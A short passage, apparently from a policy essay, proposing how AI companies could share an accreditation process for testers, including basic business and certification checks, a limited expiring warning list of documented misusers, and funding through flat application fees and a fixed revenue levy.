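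Before agreeing on the rest of the process, the companies could share the checks that involve no judgement about a particular model. These would confirm that a business exists, that its testers hold their certificates and that somebody has done background checks. A shared warning list would be more sensitive, so it should include only people whose misuse a company has documented, and entries should expire after a fixed time unless someone renews them.

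The accreditor would also need a source of income that didn't reward it for approving people. Application fees would cover some of the cost, as long as applicants paid the same whether they passed or failed. The AI companies could pay the rest through a levy based on their revenue, fixed several years ahead so that none could threaten to withdraw its money after an unwelcome decision.
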